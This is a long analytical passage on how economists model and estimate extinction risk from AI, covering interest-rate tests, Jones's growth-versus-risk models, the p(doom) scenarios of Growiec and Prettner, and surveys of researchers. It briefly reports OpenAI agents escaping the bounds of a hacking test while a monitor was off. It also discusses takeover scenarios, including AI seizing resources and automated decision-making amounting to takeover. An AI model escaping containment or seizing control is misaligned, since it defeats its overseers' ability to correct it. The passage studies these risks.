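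Naudé (2022), an economist at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, objects to how some people reason about small chances. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he uses the story of Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return with a million dollars. If you have $10 and think there is one chance in 10,000 that he will keep his word, the promise is worth $100 on average, so you should hand over the wallet. (Naudé puts the chance at one in a million, which would make the promise worth only $1.) Someone who accepts this reasoning can always be robbed by a mugger who promises more. Naudé sees the same mistake, which he calls "Pascalian fanaticism", in longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the huge number of people who might live in the future. One remedy is to ignore extremely small probabilities.

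This objection, like the comparison with Pascal's wager, fails if the probability of extinction is substantial. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction from all causes over the coming century. The case for action also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everyone alive today amounts to about eight million deaths on average.

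Naudé had a reason to think the probability was tiny, though. He argued that AI systems pose little threat as long as they work in what he calls small worlds, simple settings with known options, and he called existential risk from AI "still science fiction". It was fair to say that most systems worked in small worlds in November 2022, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were able to leave the small world of their hacking test. Naudé still urged economists to work on the subject so that longtermists would not discredit it.

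Cowen passed on the argument of Hanson, his colleague at George Mason University, to his readers in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023). His own objections, made on his blog and in interviews that year, are different. He argued that people who predict doom should publish a formal model that others can test against data, as climate scientists have done. He also asked why they weren't betting on their predictions, for example by shorting the stock market, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

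Cowen's request for a model is reasonable when somebody gives a precise probability of extinction. However, human extinction has never happened, so no one can fit a model to past cases, and this is as much a problem for people who are sure AI will be safe. Some economists have since built models that include extinction, but these models assume its probability, so they can't provide the evidence Cowen wants.

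His question about betting is easier to answer. A short sale pays only if share prices fall while the seller can still spend the money, and AI might push prices up until it killed everyone. A better bet would pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, also of George Mason, gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030, which amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Hanson's review of Yudkowsky and Soares, offers bets of up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon.

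Few people could plan their finances around such bets. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still sees a 90% chance that she will have to repay her debts and will need a pension. But if millions of people became a little less willing to save, interest rates should rise.

### What interest rates can test

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this test in January 2023. It uses real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Suppose a saver gives up a dollar of spending today and gets back e^r dollars in a year, where *r* is the real rate. Those dollars are worth less to her than money today for three reasons. She is impatient, at a rate ρ (rho). She will probably be richer, because her spending grows at a rate *g*, and extra money matters less to richer people (γ, gamma, measures how much less). She may also be dead, with a yearly risk *h*. Saving is just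 worthwhile when the interest makes up for all three:

e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−γg) × e^(−h) = 1

Taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + γg + h

Real interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, because in both cases they have less reason to save and borrowers must offer more to persuade them. Chow and his colleagues also compared growth forecasts with real rates across many countries, and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term rates.

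The figures in the table come from the formula with ρ = 1% and γ = 1, and with each risk of death spread evenly over its period. The values of ρ and γ are round numbers chosen for convenience rather than measured.

| What savers expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1.5% a year and no risk from AI | 2.5% |
| The same growth, with a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years | 2.9% |
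| The same growth, with a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 3.6% |
| The same growth, with a 15% chance of extinction within three years | 7.9% |
| Growth of 30% a year and no risk from AI | 31% |

Uncertainty makes the effect of growth on interest rates much smaller. If savers think there is a 20% chance of 30% annual growth over the next decade and otherwise expect 1.5%, the ten-year interest rate would be about 4.6%. A 20% chance of death would produce almost the same rate, because a saved dollar is worth little to someone who will be twenty times as rich and nothing to someone who will be dead.

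The yield on the US government's thirty-year inflation-protected bonds is a fairly direct measure of long-term real interest rates. It was about 1.5% when the test first appeared and about 2.5% during 2025. Yields at that level mean that investors as a group were not expecting explosive growth or near-certain doom. But they are poor evidence against Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years, because a risk of that size would add only about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to the yield. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move yields by more than that, so the one-point rise after 2023 doesn't show that investors had become worried about AI either.

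Investors might also fail to price in a real risk. A trader who foresees extinction profits only if other traders come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money, and she could lose money for years before they do. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes interest rates down. Many investors may not have thought about the risk at all. Even a large rise in rates would be hard to interpret, because rates would rise whether people expected to become rich or to die.

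### Concentrated power as the nearer danger

In 2021 Acemoglu wrote in The Washington Post that we should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He listed harms such as lost jobs and surveillance by authoritarian governments, said that AI did nothing close to true reasoning, and told readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that the article contained no argument against superintelligence being dangerous. He argued that nobody concludes climate change can't cause famines in 2100 because it is making wildfires worse today.

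Alexander is right about the logic. Acemoglu's remark about reasoning could have supported Acemoglu's conclusion, but the remark has held up poorly, and by 2026 he was himself praising AI's mathematical proofs. His concern about present harms doesn't depend on the remark.

Basu (2026), a former chief economist of the World Bank who now teaches at Cornell, expects that AGI could greatly raise living standards but also sharply reduce the demand for labour, leading to unemployment, unrest and conflict. If a few thousand people controlled AGI, even today's millionaires might end up in the underclass. He therefore proposes a "universal basic share", a limit on how much of the world's wealth any person or small group may hold. Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, now argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) that extreme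 inequality will make AI's social and political damage worse.

Basu's danger, that a few thousand people could rule through AI, depends on the AI obeying them, whereas Hinton fears that it will obey nobody. Solving alignment would therefore remove Hinton's danger but leave Basu's, or even make it worse. Basu's limit on wealth would help the people who might starve in Hanson's sudden transition, but it would not stop an AI system from seizing resources regardless of who owns the shares. Basu's danger could also lead to Hinton's, if a small group with no one to check it built a system it could not control.

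### Whether AI remains a tool

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, complained in a 2025 essay that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI. Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, which people own and use, and they usually count AI as capital, along with tractors and computers. Byrnes thinks AGI would be more like a new intelligent species that could start and run companies and decide for itself what to do.

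Jakub Growiec, a Polish professor of economics who calls himself a doomer, agrees. He says his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be normal technology, "a tool in people's hands". In his own work he replaces labour and capital with hardware and software. Hardware is whatever does physical work, including human muscles, and software is whatever processes information, including human brains, so AI competes directly with human thought. Growiec also says that publishing on the subject is a nightmare, because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors prefer to play safe. If so, the small number of economists who write about extinction is a poor guide to how many take it seriously. The film-maker Charles Ferguson, who has a doctorate in political science, similarly accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision" in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t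 Get It* (2026).

The complaint is fair for Acemoglu's growth calculation, in which AI only makes some tasks cheaper. It doesn't apply to Gans, whose AI pursues its own goal and would rob people if it gained by doing so, or to Hanson, who treats AIs as comparable to both workers and machines and discusses their possible revolt at length.

Growiec gives an example of how AI might stop being a tool without any revolt. Suppose a firm automates every job except the chief executive's. Waiting for her decisions slows the machines down, so a competitor that has automated its chief executive as well can drive the firm out of business. "All tasks" includes every managerial and political decision, so Growiec concludes that automating all tasks amounts to an AI takeover.

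That conclusion goes a little too far. Shareholders already delegate nearly every decision to managers but keep the power to dismiss them, and they could in principle do the same with an AI. They would need to understand enough of what it was doing to know when to dismiss it, and they would need a court or police force able to enforce the dismissal.

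## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

Economists who include extinction in their models take its probability as given and work out how large a risk the growth from AI would justify.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) argues that an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for *T* years and then switch it off. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* and carries a risk δ (delta) that everyone dies. After *T* years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that people are still alive is e^(−δT). Survivors keep that level of consumption for good. Society chooses *T* to make this as large as possible:

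e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is utility, the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, and being dead counts as 0. Jones shows that society should run the AI until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million. They infer such figures from what people pay to avoid small risks, so someone who would pay $10,000 to escape a one-in-a-thousand chance of death fits the estimate. Spread over 40 remaining years, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. So v is 6 today.

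Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, which he chose as a generous figure. If the yearly risk is 1%, one year of use brings a gain worth 0.10 years of consumption and an expected loss of 0.01 × 6, or 0.06, so the AI is worth using. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 0.12 and society should switch the AI off at once.

AI is therefore worth pursuing only if the yearly growth it adds is more than six times the yearly risk of extinction. If AI adds only the 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years that Acemoglu expects, the highest risk worth taking is about 0.02% a year. A forecast of modest growth lowers the risk that people should accept, so it is no reason to worry less about extinction. An AI too weak to raise growth might also be too weak to kill anyone, but that claim needs separate evidence about what the AI can do.

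As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so the gamble looks worse. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

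| | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | 55 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

Someone with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of ending the human race in return for becoming 55 times as rich. With greater risk aversion (γ = 2), society would stop using the AI after less than five years.

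### A single gamble, worked through

A simpler example shows where the difference comes from. Its numbers are invented, except for Jones's value of 6 for present life. Society can use an AI once. With probability *p* everyone dies, which is worth 0. Otherwise consumption rises tenfold.

With log utility, life after the AI is worth 6 + ln 10, or 8.30. The gamble is acceptable if

(1 − p) × 8.30 ≥ 6

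which holds for any *p* up to about 28%. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c when today's consumption is 1, so present life is still worth 6 but life after the AI is worth only 6.9. The limit falls to about 13%.

| Consumption rises by a factor of | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| Infinity | Anything short of certainty | 14% |

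With γ = 2, no amount of consumption can make life worth more than 7. People already at 6 can gain at most 1 more, so even unlimited wealth can't justify an extinction risk above one in seven. With log utility there is no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption justifies almost any risk. Jones finds that result unappealing, and economists mostly use values of γ above 1 in other work.

Ordinary growth lowers the limit further. In a second model, Jones compares a one-time risk from AI with a world that keeps growing at 2% a year without it. People in that world also approach the ceiling, but more slowly. With γ = 2, their lives are worth 6.5 on average instead of 6, which cuts the limit for unlimited wealth from 14% to about 7%.

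### If AI also lengthens life

Jones found one benefit, longer life, that can justify a large risk even when γ is high. If AI cures diseases, people gain extra years, which don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In his second model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and might also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

| | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
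|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Most of the jump in the lower two rows comes from longer life. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a life is worth 50 discounted years at a 1% death rate and about 67 at a 0.5% death rate. A 25% chance of extinction would cancel that gain, since 0.75 × 67 is about 50.

This is the best economic argument for accepting a serious risk, and it may partly explain why fast progress appeals to people who hope to live to see the cures. But it depends on the dangerous AI being the only way to get them. If safer, more specialised systems could halve the death rate nearly as soon, people would get the longer lives either way, and the limit would fall back towards the lower figures.

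Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting. The essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds both a pause for safety research and growth without AI to his model, and finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. Suppose that the tenfold gamble carries a 10% risk now but would carry only 5% after ten years of research (again, invented numbers). With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2% a year, never using the AI is worth 6, using it now is worth 6.2, and waiting is worth about 6.5, so the society should wait even though the gamble is already acceptable.

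### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

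What society should actually spend depends on whether the money works. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes on reducing the risk, Jones's condition for the best amount is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the remaining risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption (about 180), and η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

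For his main estimate, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. When Jones drew his inputs at random from wide ranges, the best share averaged above 8% and was at least 1% in most cases. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these estimates.

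The result of his equations depends heavily on how much risk the spending is assumed to remove. With Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk within a decade, the equations give optimal spending of about 40% of GDP. But if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, instead of the assumed half, the optimal spending on a 1% risk is zero. No one knows which figure is closer to the truth. Christiano doubts that his own centre will find a replacement for today's training methods, and more money might not change that.

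The possibility of spending nothing comes partly from the shape of Jones's curve, in which the first dollar is only moderately more useful than later ones. In practice, however, some precautions are very cheap. Turning on OpenAI's main monitoring system during the July tests, for example, would have cost almost nothing by these standards. The case for spending something is therefore much firmer than the case for spending 15.8%. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

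### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones treats extinction as something that happens at once or not at all. Growiec and Klaus Prettner, an economist in Vienna, allow for a disaster that arrives later. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first posted in 2025, split the future at four points:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
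- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p₄ is the chance that its goals begin well but that nobody can correct them when they later go wrong.

Doom can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go bad:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every chance is 50%, doom has a probability of 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

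They describe five ways in which the AI could fail. It might pursue a goal unrelated to people, such as making paper clips. Its definition of human welfare might leave out something people need, such as fresh water, or include something that would kill them, such as a new drug that feels wonderful. It might ignore the slowly growing side effects of very fast growth. Finally, it might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it. Few others who warn about AI discuss this last case, which requires no hostile act.

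In line with Growiec's example of the automated chief executive, they expect explosive growth only after a takeover. The boom and the danger would therefore both come after a takeover, and similar values of p(doom) can go with very different prospects. The rows below use three of their illustrative sets of numbers. The last column is the chance of a takeover that turns out well.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Chance of doom | Chance of a boom that lasts |
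|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |

Two people who both say "about 15 or 20%" could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to build the AI.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept. In their main case, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. The planner would build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would build the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build it.

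The 0.28% threshold is far stricter than anything in Jones's tables for similar values of γ, mostly because of how they value life. They measure consumption as a multiple of a minimum below which people die. Their thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption rather than 6. Someone who values life that highly compared with goods gains almost nothing from getting richer, so nearly any risk is too large.

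With a value of 6 and their other assumptions unchanged, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%, and the 196 years fall to about 63. Growiec and Prettner vary growth, impatience and γ in their tables but not this minimum, so their claim that the results are robust needs qualifying. A limit of 16% would still rule out an AI as dangerous as some of those warning about it believe.

Their estimates of what the planner would pay for safety depend less on this choice. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. The planner accepts such large cuts because the economy grows 30% a year. At that rate it recovers from an eightfold cut in about seven years, so the planner is in effect agreeing to become very rich seven years later. The figures don't show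 what people could spend out of today's incomes.

Growth might also make people safer. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face large risks but not yet rich enough to spend much on avoiding them. Under some conditions, faster growth is then better because it shortens the dangerous period. That depends on people spending their new wealth on protection, which the uncorrectable AI in Growiec and Prettner's model would prevent.

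### Why so few economists study extinction

Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, had already called extinction a blind spot of growth economics. The two exceptions he named from before Jones's work both came from an Oxford institute known for its interest in the far future. He rejected the complaint that spending money to prevent extinction neglects today's poor, arguing that they would be among the victims if the danger is only decades away. That answer is sound if he is right about the timing, and most of his other replies to critics depend on the same assumption. At the time, he opposed stopping all AI research, arguing that a ban would give up the best possible future and would probably fail under commercial pressure. He wanted regulation, slower progress and public money for safety research.

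In a lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published, Leigh tried to explain why economists have neglected extinction. He said their tools suit small changes and risks that somebody can price, and extinction is neither. He represents extinction with a term in the welfare formula that equals 1 while humanity survives and drops permanently to 0 if it dies out.

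He also gives reasons why governments spend too little on prevention. People who are not yet born can't vote, buy insurance or sue. Each country gains when another pays for safer AI, so each has a reason to wait. A government gets more notice for responding to a crisis than for preventing a catastrophe, because successful prevention leaves nothing to see. Individual voters also gain almost nothing from learning about the subject, since one vote changes so little.

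These reasons explain why too little is spent on any rare global danger, including pandemics, and they apply whether the risk from AI is large or small. More practically, Leigh suggests that economists who assess a new technology should estimate its effect on the chance of survival as well as on productivity. He argues that if a country doubles both its GDP and its risk of extinction, the national accounts will make the trade-off look much better than it is.

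### The probability, the unborn and who decides

None of these models can provide the probability of extinction. Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", yet raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from forty years of AI to none, even with log utility. Leigh calls this lack of known odds Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds. People can still use a careful model to work out which probabilities would change their decision.

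Economists also don't agree on how much to value people who don't yet exist. Leigh sets out two views from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the first, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so extinction harms only the eight billion people alive. On the second, extinction also destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed, perhaps trillions of them. Discounting future lives doesn't settle the matter, because at 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now, which few people would accept.

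Counting future people does not always favour caution. In Jones's model, if AI brings unlimited wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, because the loss of future people counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, a sufficiently low discount rate makes risks of over 90% acceptable, since future people would live longer too. Hardly anyone would act on that conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust the formula at such extremes.

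A government can avoid much of this argument. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democracies can't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

Jones's formulas treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse. The models also don't have a separate outcome for people surviving but losing control. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in p(doom) but score it as 0, the same as death. If people in the single gamble above would live on without power in a world worth 3, the highest acceptable risk with γ = 2 would rise from 13% to 23%.

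Finally, a planner who weighs everyone's interests doesn't exist, and people would make different choices. With γ = 2 and a 2% yearly risk, someone with average American consumption should switch the AI off immediately under Jones's rule. Someone with half that consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would want to keep the AI running for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Growiec and Prettner expect that the decision will in practice fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low fear of existential risk and who may feel that their rivals leave them no choice.

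## Where the probabilities of extinction come from

Hinton, Hubinger and others base their probabilities of extinction on personal judgment, not measurements. They believe their figures, whereas Jones made up the yearly risks in his model. Researchers have also surveyed many people's judgments, and some writers estimate the chance of each of several steps toward extinction and multiply those chances together.

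### How Hinton chose his figures

Hinton said in 2024 that he reached his best-known figure, "sort of 10 to 20%", by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew. He said he himself thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but didn't say so because other people thought it was less.

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% already includes his colleagues' opinions. It is sensible to move towards the views of well-informed people who disagree with you, but anyone who lists Hinton's estimate beside his colleagues' figures as further evidence is counting their opinions twice.

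His September 2026 figure came instead from his interviewer, Victoria Derbyshire of BBC Newsnight, who asked him about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years. Hinton replied that 1% would be "very foolish" and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knew how to give a sensible one, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He might also have called 5% or 20% reasonable if she had asked about those.

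Hinton's new estimate of a 10% chance within ten years implies a higher annual risk than his December 2024 estimate of 10 to 20% within thirty years. If the risk is spread evenly, the new estimate works out to about 1% a year and the old one to about 0.4 to 0.7%. He also told Newsnight that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now expects it in perhaps ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

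Reporters often get these details wrong. The same Chinese article credits Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's period as "within the next decade" in the text, but its summary gives it as "this decade", which would leave only about four years. In a later interview, Hinton gave 10 to 20% as the chance of catastrophic harm, not extinction, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. He called it a gut feeling. He had already told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", Axios reports.

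### Different events behind similar numbers

Other well-known estimates range from zero to near certainty. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives estimates by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Yudkowsky. Axios reports estimates by Elon Musk and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites social media posts by LeCun and Yampolskiy.

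| | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia | 0% | AI destroys the world | By 2030 |
| LeCun | Under 1% | Existential catastrophe | None given |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe for civilisation | None given |
| Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not defined | None given |
| Yampolskiy | 99% or 99.99% | Existential catastrophe | None given |
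| Yudkowsky | Near certainty | Everyone dies | None, but only if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods |

Amodei's range covers disasters from which humanity might recover, so he could believe it and still think extinction fairly unlikely. Yudkowsky's claim applies only if someone builds such a system. A reader who agrees with him completely, but thinks there is a 70% chance that governments will prevent this, should put the overall risk at about 30%. Yampolskiy has given two figures, and the lower one, 99%, leaves a hundred times as much chance of survival as the higher one, 99.99%, though it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish them.

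Huang and Hinton contradict each other less than they appear to, because most of the decade that Hinton's estimate covers comes after 2030. In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang objects that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He is right about how Hinton arrived at his number, but the objection applies equally to Huang's own estimate of zero, which needs more support than any other estimate because it leaves no room for error.

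### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

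AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean well above the median. For example, five people who answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% have a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%, close to the actual results. The headline "AI researchers put the risk at 18%" would therefore exaggerate the typical researcher's estimate.

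The doubling of the median also overstates how far opinion moved. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so if 49% of the pooled group, rather than 51%, had answered 10% or more, the median would probably have been 5%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Neither survey measures the risk of extinction alone, because the question also covers disempowerment. Someone who sees a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 9% chance that people survive under the permanent control of machines should answer 10%, and so should someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction and no chance of that kind of survival.

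The wording of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts assigned the three versions at random. In 2023, two had a median answer of 5% and the third had 10%, according to the group's *FAQ*. The third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That should be no more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, so the medians are inconsistent. Perhaps mentioning control made a particular disaster easier to imagine.

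Wording had an even larger effect when AI Impacts asked about dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But they didn't expect the same chance of every occupation being automated until 2098, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Since the answers to two similar questions differed by 56 years, they are rough impressions, and the answers about extinction are unlikely to be more exact.

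When asked about the next thirty years, 83% of the respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. These results are compatible with the estimates of extinction risk, since a person can put the chance of a disaster at 10% and still worry more about something she thinks is certain.

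### The researchers who didn't reply

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth replied. The replies show for certain only that about 760 published researchers, or 4% of those invited, put the risk at 10% or more. The results apply to researchers in general only if those who replied are similar to those who did not.

AI Impacts has good reasons to think that the people who answered its survey were fairly similar to those who didn't, at least in 2023, when 15% replied. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention extinction. The group offered payment, so people had a reason to take part other than concern about AI. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about human extinction.

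AI Impacts also looked separately at people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, and their median was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is strong evidence that worried activists did not produce the result, but for many of the people who had hardly considered the question, 5% may just have meant "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Some groups were still under-represented. Women replied less often and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably also included too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less of their research.

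Self-selection is a much bigger problem when people choose to attend an event. Before the speakers began at a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The wording and answer format differed slightly from the survey's, and AI had improved since then, but people who attend such a discussion are likely to be worried already. At a February 2026 gathering of leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the median estimate among 59 people was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The attendees know the subject well, but many of them chose their careers because they thought the danger was serious.

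The same caution applies to a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

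### Months of argument in the Persuasion Tournament

If people's estimates differ because they haven't heard each other's reasons, discussion should bring the estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary political and economic questions, and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. From June to October they made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other. The institute paid prizes for good forecasts and useful explanations.

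Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the AI specialists and the superforecasters. At the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. (The institute counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.) For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

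The forecasts behind the medians vary enormously. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the forecasts for extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%. With a spread this wide, the method of averaging matters more than any single forecast, and no method of combining the forecasts into "the expert view" is neutral. The ordinary average of the two ends of that range is 18.5%, but their geometric mean, which economists and forecasters often use for numbers of very different sizes, is about 0.06%.

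The institute then studied why the two sides disagreed. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. By the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

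The participants could explain each other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They agreed about much of what AI would do by 2030, but differed more about later decades and about which side had to prove its case. The sceptics considered extinction an extraordinary claim that needed very good evidence, and expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The worried group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous by default, and that anyone who expected it to go well had to explain why.

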